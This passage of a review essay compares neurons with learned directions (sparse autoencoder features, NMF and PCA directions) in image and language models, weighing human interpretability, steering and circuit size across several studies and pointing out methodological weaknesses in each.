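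After this selection, the relationship between interpretability and steering vanished (τ = −0.07, confidence interval −0.20 to 0.07). Wang and colleagues concluded that, for the features that steer best, interpretability is at best irrelevant. But this comparison measured steering by the percentage by which selection improved each SAE's score, rather than by the score itself, and this penalises SAEs that already steered well. Suppose selection raises one SAE from 0.10 to 0.30 and another from 0.20 to 0.40. Both gain 0.20, and the second steers better before and after selection, but its improvement is only 100%, compared with 200% for the first. If the second SAE also has the better explanation score, this pair counts as a disagreement between interpretability and steering.

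The comparison shows that a better average explanation score doesn't predict how much an SAE will benefit from selection. It doesn't measure how clear the selected features are, because the score was still averaged over the whole SAE. It remains unknown whether the clearest of the selected features steer better or worse than the rest.

According to Arad and colleagues, Paulo and colleagues found a weak negative correlation, on average, between how well activation-based descriptions of features perform and the features' causal role. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that selecting the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer towards it.

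### When clear features do steer well

Poor labels may partly explain the weak relationship. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced machine-written descriptions with tags that people had added to posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They matched a feature to a tag such as "baseball" if the feature was active much more often in posts with the tag than in posts without it, and kept the matches with the best combination of precision and recall.

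On several of the sites, the selected features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights for each concept. Leaving out the procedure's filter by output score made little difference, so choosing features only by how closely they matched a human label was enough to find many that steered well. SAEs with more active features steered about as well as the sparsest ones, though Wang and colleagues' results might suggest otherwise.

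However, topics are probably the easiest case. A text about baseball usually stays on baseball, so a feature that detects the topic may well promote it too. A feature that detects the word "primary" may not promote that word, because a different word usually follows it. Jørgensen and Hansen also required at least 50 examples of each tag, which favoured popular topics, and they chose the best steering strength for each feature separately.

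They also found that the judge sometimes gave a concept rating of 0 to answers that were closely related to the label or matched it exactly. These errors lower the measured steering of features that work, and if they are common enough, they will also weaken any correlation between steering and explanation scores.

### Features found by AI agents

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find the best feature for a concept among the 131,072 in an SAE. The 20 concepts included Portuguese text, job postings and descriptions of symptoms. Each agent could write its own test texts and see which features they activated, but it could not try steering, so it had to choose a feature entirely by its activations.

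The selectivity score is 100 × (2q − 1), where q is the probability that a random text about the concept activates the feature more than a random text about something else. Perfect separation scores 100 and chance scores 0. For steering, a judge rated from 0 to 4 how much of the concept appeared in the model's answers. The steering score is the increase in this rating over the higher-rated of two controls, ordinary answers and answers steered in a random direction, as a percentage of the full scale.

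Kimi K3, the best of the ten agents overall, scored 92.9 for selectivity and 30.3 for steering. Reference features chosen by experts scored 98.9 and 57.8, so Kimi K3 reached 94% of the reference score for selectivity but only 52% for steering. The highest steering score of any agent was 31.5.

Individual cases varied. For Portuguese, the feature GPT-5.6 Sol chose separated the texts perfectly and scored 88.8 for steering, slightly above the reference. For property listings, two agents rejected a feature because it also responded to some other advertisements. Kimi K3 accepted it, and it steered better than their more selective choices. However, it damaged the text in 52.5% of answers, compared with 32.5%.

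The comparison with the reference features probably exaggerates the gap. Some of them came from public steering presets, so someone had already picked them for steering well. Tan and colleagues also used different rules to set the steering strength for the reference features and the agents' choices. Still, the reference features show that a feature can be highly selective and also steer well, and that an agent can find a highly selective feature without finding one that does both.

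### Equal pushes

A researcher who wants to compare the effects of two features fairly has to decide what counts as an equal push. In Wang and colleagues' steering formula, the push is α times a scale such as the feature's maximum activation. With that scale, if one feature peaks at 5 and another at 50, the same α pushes the model ten times as far along the second.

Zhang and colleagues compared two sets of coefficients for the same features, not clear features with unclear ones, but their results show how much the rule for matching patches can affect a comparison. In the Llama experiment with "is" and "are", they also measured how far each patch moved the difference between the two logits. The effects of the two sets differed by an average of 0.18 when the patches had equal total length, and by 0.02 when the patches were matched by their overall shift in next-word probabilities.

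A harder test on Gemma-2-9B used coefficients whose patches had the same length as the original at every token but pointed in a different direction. The effects differed by 0.75 on average. Matching the shift in probabilities reduced the average difference to 0.03 and cut the number of disagreements about the answer from 77 to 8, among the 478 inputs where the matching succeeded.

Some of this agreement comes from the method itself, because the matched probabilities include those of the two possible answers. Zhang and colleagues also tried leaving the answers out. On the Llama inputs, the average difference remained small, at 0.03. For a choice between "himself" and "herself" in Gemma-2-2B, leaving the answers out made the effects differ more than not rescaling the patches. On 24 of these inputs, matching the length at each token gave the closest agreement, so no single rule was best for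 both tasks.

Wang and colleagues chose the best steering strength for each feature, so they did not have to define what counts as an equal push for different features. But that strength may be far from any that the feature has on ordinary text.

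## In image networks, do neurons or learned directions do better?

In two convolutional image networks, people recognised the pattern behind a learned direction 4 to 9 percentage points more often than the pattern behind a neuron. It is less clear whether these networks rely more on the learned directions, because two measures of importance gave different results for the same network.

Neurons did better than the random rotations that Zhou and colleagues tried in AlexNet, but directions that an algorithm learns from the activations are a stronger baseline.

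### A matched direction for each neuron

Colin and colleagues ran the comparison on ResNet50 and VGG16, two networks that classify photographs. In the 2026 version of their paper, they recruited 481 people online and tested 80 neurons from each network, with one learned direction to match each neuron. The 2024 version, which has the same ResNet50 scores, describes how they found the match:

1. Take the 2,500 photographs that activate the neuron most strongly and the 400 that activate it least.
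2. Record the whole layer's activations on the top 300.
3. Use non-negative matrix factorisation to find ten directions in those activations.
4. Keep the direction that is the strongest of the ten on the largest number of the 300 photographs.
5. Rank all 2,900 photographs by their activation along this direction.

Participants then did the forced-choice task, picking which of two new photographs belonged with nine that strongly activated a unit. Each person completed 40 trials, each about a different unit, and the units were either all neurons or all learned directions.

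Suppose a polysemantic neuron responds to dog snouts and car wheels, and its top 300 photographs contain 180 snouts and 120 wheels. The factorisation can give each pattern its own direction, and the selection rule then picks the one for snouts. People in the learned-direction group see nine snouts, while those in the neuron group see perhaps five snouts and four wheels. The snouts alone are easier to recognise than the mixture, but they account for only part of what the neuron does, and no participant sees the direction for wheels.

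However, the task can make the neuron seem easier to interpret than it is. The correct new photograph will show either a snout or a wheel, and the reference images include both, so participants can match it to one of them without finding anything that all nine have in common. The task may therefore hide some of the advantage of learned directions, although the selection rule may exaggerate it.

The match between neuron and direction is also rather loose. The factorisation uses the whole layer's activations on the neuron's top photographs, so the chosen direction represents whatever is prominent in the layer on those photographs, and the neuron may contribute little to it.

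### How much better were the learned directions?

The table gives the share of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%.

| Experiment | Learned directions | Neurons | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 83.5% | 78.8% | 4.7 points |
| ResNet50, with a control for image category | 85.1% | 76.2% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16 | 81.5% | 77.1% | 4.4 points |

If participants either knew the answer or guessed, correcting for lucky guesses doubles each gap. In the first row, they would then have known the answer in 67% of trials with learned directions and about 58% with neurons.

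That first result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), and it depended on how Colin and colleagues chose the direction. When they kept the direction that was most often the strongest over all 2,900 photographs, instead of over the top 300, accuracy was 81%, not significantly better than for neurons (p = 0.16). They settled on the top-300 rule after further analysis of both options. The experiment with the category control gave much stronger evidence (p < 0.001), though it used the same rule.

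Scores also vary between studies by about as much as they differ between neurons and directions. Zimmermann and colleagues' participants had scored about 83% on nearly the same ResNet50 neurons, 4 points higher than Colin and colleagues' participants. Comparing a learned direction's score from one study with a neuron's score from another would therefore be misleading. The comparison within each experiment avoids this problem because both groups did the same task under the same conditions.

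### Recognising the category instead of the pattern

Colin and colleagues show a trial that participants can solve by category alone. The photographs that activate the neuron least include monkeys, and one of the two new photographs also shows a monkey. A participant can rule that photograph out and choose the other without knowing what the nine strongly activating photographs share.

To make this harder, they looked for weakly activating photographs from the same categories as the strongly activating ones. If a neuron's top photographs showed beagles and teapots, the opposite panel should show them too, so that only the visual pattern would distinguish the panels. When they could not find ten suitable photographs among the 400 weakest, they widened the categories one step at a time, up to three, using a database that arranges words from specific to general. "Beagle" might become "hound"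 and then "hunting dog".

This only partly fixed the problem. Some trials matched the categories exactly, but others matched them only broadly, and the broader the category, the more the two panels could still differ in the kind of object they showed. After inspecting the trials, Colin and colleagues concluded that some shortcuts remained.

The control nearly doubled the overall gap, from 4.7 to 8.9 points. Accuracy fell for neurons and rose slightly for learned directions, as we would expect if people had relied on categories more often when judging neurons. But the increase in the gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), so it may be due to chance. The control is good evidence that category shortcuts do not explain the advantage of learned directions, but only weak evidence that the shortcuts had made that advantage look smaller.

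### Deeper layers

Learned directions had a larger advantage in deeper layers. In the last of ResNet50's four blocks of layers, the gap was 8.2 points without the category control and 17.1 points with it. In another ResNet50 experiment in the 2024 version, synthetic images replaced four of the nine reference photographs in each panel. Participants did worse overall, scoring 80.0% for learned directions and 74.1% for neurons, but the gap in the last block was 18.9 points.

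Neurons in the last block should also allow the most shortcuts. Layers near the output separate image classes, so a neuron there may respond strongly to fish and hardly at all to dogs. Someone who sees fish on one side and dogs on the other can solve the trial without working out whether the neuron responds to scales, fins or water. That may be why accuracy for neurons in this block fell so much when the categories were matched.

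Researchers therefore have less reason to abandon neurons when they study early layers than when they study late ones. An average over the whole network hides this difference and depends on how many units they sample from each depth.

### The basis can change which network looks clearer

The choice of basis also affects comparisons between networks. With the category control, ResNet50's neurons scored 76.2%, slightly below the 77.1% for VGG16's neurons. ResNet50's learned directions scored 85.1%, above VGG16's 81.5%. Someone who tested only neurons might think VGG16 was clearer.

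The reversal is less dramatic than it sounds. The neuron scores differ by 0.9 points, which is less than the margin of error on the ResNet50 score alone (±1.6 points), so they are better described as a tie. If we use the ResNet50 scores without the category control, ResNet50 is ahead on both neurons and learned directions.

Colin and colleagues explain the pattern by how closely the learned directions line up with individual neurons. Their alignment score, where higher means closer, was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. If a network spreads its features over more neurons, looking at its neurons one at a time will make it seem harder to interpret than it is.

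In the abstract of their March 2026 preprint, Colin and colleagues call this "greater superposition" in ResNet50. In the abstract of the journal version, they say only that the lower alignment is consistent with "potentially more superposed" representations. The weaker claim is right, because a low alignment score shows that the directions are spread over neurons, but not whether there are too many of them to fit at right angles.

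The same problem may affect Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that newer and larger image networks are no easier to interpret. They tested individual units, so their result could reflect how features are spread across units, and the nine networks might rank differently if tested on learned directions.

### Do the learned directions also matter more?

The 2024 and 2026 versions differ on importance. In 2024, Colin and colleagues set each neuron or learned direction to zero on the 300 photographs that activated it most, and measured the average drop in the network's logit. The drop was significantly larger for learned directions (p < 0.001) in every block of ResNet50 except the first, and the difference grew with depth. They concluded that learned directions were better on both criteria.

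In the 2026 version they used gradient times input instead. They found no significant difference in ResNet50 and only a small one in VGG16.

One weakness of the 2024 test is that removing a learned direction usually changes more of the activation than removing a neuron. Suppose four neurons each have an activation of 3 and the output is their sum, 12. A learned direction spread evenly over all four is (½, ½, ½, ½), and multiplying it by a coefficient of 6 gives the activation. Setting one neuron to zero lowers the output by 3. Setting the direction's coefficient to zero lowers it by 12, because this removes the activity of all four neurons. The direction therefore looks four times as important as a neuron, even though the test removed four times as much activity to measure its effect.

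This can't fully explain the disagreement. The output in this example is linear, so gradient times input gives the same two numbers, 3 × 1 = 3 for the neuron and 6 × 2 = 12 for the direction. If the two versions otherwise compared the same units on the same photographs, the later layers must respond to a complete removal differently than their gradients predict.

The gradient could be misleading because of saturation, and the ablation could be misleading because removing a large pattern may leave an activation that no real photograph produces. It is hard to say which result is closer to the truth without a further test.

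The claim that one basis is better on both criteria therefore has much less support. Learned directions are easier to recognize in both networks, but their advantage in importance depends on the measure. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that neurons and learned directions matter equally. The abstract of the 2026 version contains no claim about importance, and its case for learned directions is based on the human experiments.

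### Principal components in AlexNet

In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) also compared neurons with distributed directions, using the principal components of AlexNet's activations as the directions. They favoured the principal components on both criteria.

They first measured how much of the variation in a layer's activations a few directions could explain. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 neurons, the first 42 components explained 80% of the variance. It took the 2,782 most variable neurons to explain the same amount.

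By definition, no set of directions at right angles can explain more variance than the same number of principal components, so neurons could not have done better in this comparison. The size of the gap still shows that the neurons' activations are strongly correlated. If they were uncorrelated, the neurons could serve as the principal components and the two counts would be equal.

Variance is also only indirect evidence of importance. Dey and colleagues recorded activations before the ReLU, so some of the variance they counted comes from differences among negative values, which the ReLU removes before the next layer.

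In a more direct test, Dey and colleagues removed components or neurons one after another, starting with those that varied most, and tracked the network's accuracy. In most layers, accuracy fell faster when they removed components. Removing many units together is useful because it can expose redundant neurons.

But the comparison matches the number of units removed, not the amount of variance. Removing 42 components from the first fully connected layer takes away 80% of its variance, far more than removing 42 neurons does. A researcher with time to study only 42 units would probably learn more about AlexNet from the components. To test whether the network relies more on components for the same amount of activity, Dey and colleagues would have had to remove equal shares of the variance from both bases.

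### Recognising a gradual change

The human test in this study covered a unit's whole range instead of only its extremes. Dey and colleagues picked points at regular intervals along a component or neuron and found the image patches whose activations were closest to each point. In order, the patches should show a gradual change, such as an edge turning. Participants saw the patches both in order and shuffled, and had to say which version changed coherently from left to right.

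On average, the 22 participants did better with components than with neurons in every layer of AlexNet. The difference was largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

The way Dey and colleagues chose the patches may have favoured components. Suppose 100 neurons always have equal activations, so that real images lie on a single line through activation space. A point along one neuron's axis might have that neuron at 2 and the other 99 at 0. The closest real activation has all 100 neurons at 0.02, which is almost the same as having them all at 0. Moving along the neuron's axis therefore hardly changes which patches are closest, and participants have little to put in order. The principal component runs along the line, so moving along it selects patches from the line's whole length.

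Real neurons are less correlated than this, but the effect should occur to some degree wherever many neurons vary together. A neuron can score poorly because its response follows no clear pattern, or because changing it alone leads to activations that no image produces.

### Distributed does not mean sparse

Principal components are distributed over many neurons, as sparse autoencoder directions usually are, but they are not sparse. An image typically has a nonzero value on nearly every component, so a full description must include nearly all of them. The values can also be negative, in which case the two ends of a component stand for opposite things. Dey and colleagues' results support using distributed directions in AlexNet, but they don't show that sparsity would help further, because the comparison included no sparse dictionary.

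The choice of algorithm can matter as much as the choice between neurons and distributed directions. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested several algorithms on an artificial layer of 28 edge detectors. The detectors differed in three known ways: the angle of the edge, its frequency (how closely spaced the stripes are) and its phase (which side is light and which is dark). The algorithms had to recover these dimensions from the activations.

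Independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, recovered all three. Principal component analysis missed the angle. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which Colin and colleagues used to learn their directions, recovered none of them.

This test suited some algorithms better than others. Edges can lie at any angle, so a good direction had to represent a continuous change, whereas non-negative factorisation is designed to find parts that add up. The researchers also judged success by looking at images generated along each direction, and warned that they might see the dimensions they expected. Still, the result shows that comparing neurons with one kind of learned direction does not settle how they compare with another.

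Klindt and colleagues also used their automated measure of visual similarity to search for directions in convolutional networks that are clearer than single neurons. Their work adds support from a different method, but the measure is less reliable in later layers, where Colin and colleagues found the largest differences.

### What these experiments leave open

Neither team asked people to name anything. In the 2024 version, Colin and colleagues called their score only a loose proxy for interpretability and said that a feature can score well without being interpretable. Checking whether a written description fits a wide range of inputs would come closer to testing whether people can name a feature. *Beyond Top Activations*, published at a computer vision conference in 2026, does this for neurons, using crowd-sourced ratings of 180 inputs per neuron. It does not assess how well an explanation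 describes the neuron's effect on the output.

Colin and colleagues' measures also concentrate on the strongest activations. They drew the reference photographs from the 150 images that activate a unit most and, in 2024, measured importance on the top 300. Oikarinen and Weng report in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that the highest activations account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that weaker activations often come from very different inputs. So people may recognise the photographs that activate a neuron most and still not know what it responds to at weaker activations, which account for most of its effect. The same could be true of learned directions, but these experiments did not test that.

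Colin and colleagues compared individual neurons with matched directions, so their results do not show which basis is better as a whole. They computed a separate set of ten directions for each neuron and kept one from each set. The 80 directions they tested in each network come from many different layers and do not form a single dictionary, so nobody could use them to describe everything a layer represents. If a full dictionary needs several directions to replace each neuron, a researcher has to weigh the gain in clarity per direction against having more directions to study.

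The networks are also old. AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50 are convolutional networks from 2012 to 2015. Many newer image networks are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies SAEs to vision transformers and requires that explanations be understandable to people, testable in controlled experiments and precise enough to change the network's behaviour. That is close to requiring both criteria, but it does not establish that SAE features meet them better than neurons do.

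Colin and colleagues' task may also work less well on vision transformers. According to *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), showing people the top images works only if a feature corresponds to a particular place in the picture, and some features in vision transformers do not. People may fail to recognise a feature that depends on the whole scene, even when it follows a simple rule.

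*Bag of Dims* also gives evidence that a new basis may be unnecessary in some transformers. It covers seven models, including two vision transformers, and uses only the sign of each activation coordinate. For language tokens, counting matching signs detected 175 categories almost perfectly, and a trained classifier did only slightly better. But the method combines many coordinates, so it doesn't show that people could recognise or name what any single coordinate represents.

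## In language models, do neurons or learned directions do better?

In language models, learned directions are clearly easier for people to understand than neurons. They once seemed to have an equally large advantage in accounting for the output with few units, but much of that advantage came from comparing them with the wrong neurons.

### The case for learned directions

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One of the model's neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The SAE they studied most had 4,096 features.

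A member of Bricken's team rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. To avoid relying on the examples that activated each unit most strongly, the team divided each unit's activation range into 11 intervals, and the rater scored 412 of them separately. A high score required a confident, specific hypothesis that fitted both the examples and the tokens the unit promoted. The team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and a score of 0 meant the rater could not form a hypothesis.

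The gap is very large, but it comes from one rater who had helped write the paper. The rubric also mixes the two criteria, since a unit lost points if its effect on the output didn't fit its description. The model is also a hard case for neurons, because it has only 512 of them to process all kinds of text.

A researcher who looked only at neurons would have missed a feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. The feature's direction gives a weight of at least 0.1 to 27 neurons. The neuron whose activations follow the feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of that mixture.

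Bricken and colleagues also had a language model, Claude, describe each feature or neuron from the text that activated it, then use the description to predict which tokens it would promote. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The feature descriptions, though based on the input, therefore also helped predict the output. But the model they studied has only one layer of neurons, which feeds almost directly into the output. In deeper models, Arad and colleagues found that early features often track the input without promoting related words.

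### Circuits built from features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to whole circuits. They trained SAEs throughout Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, and looked for the features that make it choose the right verb form after openings such as "The secretaries near the cars". In circuits built from SAE features, fewer than 100 units explained most of the behaviour, while circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half.

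People also rated how interpretable the units were, from 0 to 100.

| Units rated | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Most important for verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Most important for classifying professions | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Here the features with the largest effects were clearer than random ones, unlike in most of the studies that compared clarity with importance. The rating task may explain some of this difference. Raters saw the tokens whose probabilities changed most when a feature was ablated, so they had more information about features with strong, consistent effects.

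People could interpret learned directions well enough to reduce a classifier's reliance on gender. Marks and colleagues trained the classifier to recognise professions from biographies, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then examined the important directions and removed those that seemed to be about gender, which raised accuracy for professions on balanced data from 61.9% to 88.5%. Nobody could interpret the neurons well enough to do the same, so the researchers used balanced data to find neurons that affected the model's use of gender. Even with that advantage, removing those neurons raised accuracy only to 75.5%.

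### Which numbers count as neurons?

Arora and colleagues found a flaw in the comparison. Marks and colleagues counted any single coordinate of the model's internal vectors as a neuron, including coordinates with no nonlinearity before them.

The feed-forward block of a language model, also called an MLP, first expands its input into a long vector and applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which gives the MLP activations, h. It then multiplies h by a matrix W to get the shorter MLP output, W h, and adds this output to the residual stream, a running sum that later layers take as input.

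The nonlinear function gives the activations a privileged basis, as explained earlier for the ReLU. The output has no privileged basis because, as with word embeddings, an engineer could rotate it and adjust the weights without changing the model's predictions.

Suppose one neuron has an activation of 2 and its column of W is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). It adds (1, −1, 1, 1) to the output. A circuit made of activations needs one unit to capture this contribution, while a circuit made of output coordinates needs four. In a real model the output has thousands of coordinates, so the difference can be much larger.

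Arora and colleagues repeated the verb test on Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. They scored every unit on 300 sentence pairs that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, kept the units with the highest scores, and replaced the rest with their average values. They measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs for each of four sentence types. When they scored units with integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

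Marks and colleagues also used their broad definition of a neuron for the human ratings in the table, so their ratings of about 30 may understate how clear MLP activations are. This can't explain the median of 0 in the one-layer model, because Bricken and colleagues rated neurons that came after a ReLU.

### A better score for neurons

The remaining gap closed when Arora and colleagues changed how they estimated each neuron's importance. Relevance patching, or RelP, multiplies the change in a unit's value between two inputs by a gradient, but it computes the gradient through a simplified copy of the model:

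score = (z − z′) × ∂m*/∂z,

where z and z′ are the unit's values on the two inputs and m* is the output measure in the copy. The copy gives the same output as the original on the input under study, but treats parts of the computation as constants when it calculates gradients.

Llama's nonlinear function multiplies its input u by a number σ(u) between 0 and 1. For u = 2, σ(u) is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The ordinary gradient there is 1.09, so gradient times input gives 2.18, which is more than the output. RelP holds σ(u) constant at 0.88, so it gives 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, which matches the output exactly. RelP also holds constant the normalisation of each layer's input and the attention pattern, which determines how much information each position takes from the others.

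Gradient times input needs a further correction when numbers are multiplied. Each Llama neuron multiplies two numbers. If they are 3 and 2, the product is 6, but gradient times input assigns a credit of 6 to each number, or 12 in total. RelP halves the gradients, so each number gets 3 and the total credit equals the product.

RelP needs one backward pass, while the version of integrated gradients that Arora and colleagues used needs ten. *RelP* (2025) reports that in several language models the method's scores follow the results of activation patching more closely than ordinary gradients do, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Because RelP holds attention patterns fixed, its scores omit any effect a neuron has through changing where the model attends. But Arora and colleagues used RelP's simplified copy of the model only to choose the neurons. They tested the resulting circuits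 on the original model, where leaving out important neurons would have lowered faithfulness.

With RelP, circuits of about 200 MLP neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, about the same as SAE circuits of that size. The SAE circuits could also include an error term, which holds whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. This term is an entire vector but counts as one unit, so comparing circuits by number of units probably favours the SAEs. In tests on two Gemma 2 models, MLP activations also gave far smaller circuits than MLP outputs and performed similarly to SAE features.

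These results concern how few units suffice for a behaviour, and they don't show that people can understand those units. For one sentence type, Arora and colleagues listed automatically generated descriptions of the most important neurons. Each neuron had two descriptions, because activations in Llama can be positive or negative and the two signs may go with different inputs. Among the top neurons on the subject noun, one description mentioned production processes in chemistry and another mentioned the word "Times". Neither is obviously related to singular and plural.

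Sometimes the description was at fault. For the highest-scoring neuron on the subject noun, the description of the negative side included "direct references to objects or concepts". Arora and colleagues read the neuron's strongest examples and found that it responded negatively to plural subjects in English, such as "they". That pattern is nameable and relevant to the task, though the neuron's positive side was less clean.

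### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Arora and colleagues then asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", the model has to connect Dallas with Texas and Texas with its capital. Earlier work on a different model had found learned features for these steps, and Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in neurons.

RelP gave 257 neurons a score of at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely answers. The researchers chose 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: six neurons for "capital", six for "state", two for "Dallas", two for "Texas", four for "say a capital" and three for "say Austin".

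They steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. Changing the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 questions about capitals.

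Some important neurons in this model evidently have names that fit their effects. But the researchers chose these 23 of the 257 (9%) because they had good descriptions, so they provide little evidence of how many important neurons do. The group names are also less precise than they seem. Of the two "Dallas" neurons, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas.

The other 234 neurons could be hard to name for different reasons. Some may have clear meanings that the automatic descriptions missed, like the neuron for plural subjects. Some may do general work that has little to do with Texas, such as producing a fluent answer. Others may be polysemantic, or make sense only as part of a pattern over several neurons. A learned direction could be easier to name in either of those cases. To find out, someone would have to rate all 257 neurons without knowing their scores.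 A separate test could measure the faithfulness of the 23 alone. If their faithfulness was low, the readable account of how the model reaches "Austin" would omit most of the computation.

The researchers had also removed 12 neurons by hand because these neurons appeared in every dataset traced and at many positions. They are always active, and they scored highly here because this version of RelP compares each activation with zero instead of with its average.

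### What an SAE leaves out

Arora and colleagues prefer neurons partly because an SAE only approximates the activations. If h is the activation and ĥ the reconstruction, the difference h − ĥ belongs to no feature. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that no manipulation of the features can reach this remainder, so the quality of reconstruction limits what an SAE analysis can establish. It measures that quality as

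1 − ‖h − ĥ‖ / ‖h‖.

This score is stricter than explained variance. If the remainder is 30% as long as the activation, the score is 0.7, although only 9% (0.3²) of the squared length is unexplained.

The remainder can strongly affect the output. In Pythia-70M, it accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance, and Marks and colleagues found that removing the remainders in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the one-layer model's activations, the model lost 21% of the benefit that its neurons gave to text prediction. A dictionary of 131,072 features cut this loss to 5.5%.

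However, enlarging the dictionary also creates a problem, because it changes the features. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With 4,096 they found three, and with 16,384 they found many more. They called this feature splitting. One of their dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

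Bricken and colleagues regarded feature splitting as fairly harmless, since a small dictionary may usefully summarize the finer features in a large one. Splitting is a bigger problem for researchers who measure a circuit's size by counting features, because the count depends on the dictionary size they choose. The same circuit might use one general feature in a small dictionary and ten specific ones in a large dictionary.

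A feature can also miss cases that a related feature picks up. The Arabic feature did not respond to several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", but another Arabic feature did. "Arabic script" is therefore a slightly wrong description of the first feature, although the two together cover the script better. Arora and colleagues count such effects against SAEs, along with the cost of training them. Neurons come with the model, need no reconstruction and do not change from one SAE training run to the next.

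*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined 13 transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. In late layers, nearly half of the active learned features each tracked a single neuron. Learned features still tend to get higher average explanation scores than neurons, possibly because a transcoder copies the neurons that are already easy to interpret and finds new directions for the rest.

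### Too many neurons to read

The main objection to neuron circuits is their size. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections are even harder to interpret. In the verb task, they needed about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons to reach a faithfulness of 80%. They propose grouping the neurons and writing better automatic descriptions. Grouping gives up some of the simplicity of using neurons, because a person then has to interpret sets of neurons again.

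They also suggest that newer architectures may make neurons sparser, for instance by sending each token through only some of a layer's blocks. But a neuron that is rarely active can still be polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain this with an example in which a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A to D, are each always followed by a different token.

- If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82.
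- If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. Its average loss is ln 2, or 0.69.

Training therefore favours the neuron with two unrelated meanings. Bricken and colleagues trained models with very sparse activations but did not get cleanly interpretable neurons.

### Do the same units recur?

A circuit is more useful if the units that matter for one example of a task also matter for the next. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each example they took the top 10% of units by importance. The circuit for the task consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these sets. They then measured two things:

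- **Reuse** is the average share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit.
- The **specificity gap** is the accuracy a task loses when researchers ablate its own circuit, minus the average it loses when they ablate another task's circuit.

Across five models, median reuse for neurons was only about 4%, but the specificity gap was 27 to 29 percentage points. For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, reuse was 78 to 89%, but the gap was at most about 5 points, so ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own.

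In Gemma-2-2B, the only model where Li and Subramani tested SAE features, the features behaved much like neurons instead of combining the advantages of both bases.

| Gemma-2-2B | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Average units in a task's circuit | 2,242 | 226 |

Most of the difference in reuse came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Without addition, the averages would be about 13% for features and 10% for neurons.

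The feature circuits were ten times smaller, which seems to contradict Arora and colleagues' finding that neurons are as sparse as SAE features. Part of the difference comes from the selection rule, because Li and Subramani ranked only features whose activation differed between two versions of the input. The top 10% was therefore about 24,000 neurons for each example, but only about 1,100 to 3,100 features. Arora and colleagues compared how well circuits of each size reproduced the behaviour, which is a fairer test of sparsity. Still, the smaller feature circuits affected accuracy about as much as the neuron circuits did, and a circuit of 226 units is easier to read than one of 2,242.

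Arora and colleagues' circuit of 200 neurons worked on new sentences of the same types, so low reuse also doesn't mean that the circuit was a fluke. An example's top 10% includes thousands of neurons that contribute very little, and these can vary while a small core stays the same. For most tasks, ablating the neurons that did recur reduced accuracy much more than ablating a random set of the same size.

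A more serious problem is that the circuit depends on the scoring method. Li and Subramani compared RelP with a form of integrated gradients on the same task and found that only 16% of the neurons selected by at least one method were selected by both. If each method selected 100 neurons, the two lists would share about 28, so someone who named every neuron on one list would miss most of the other.

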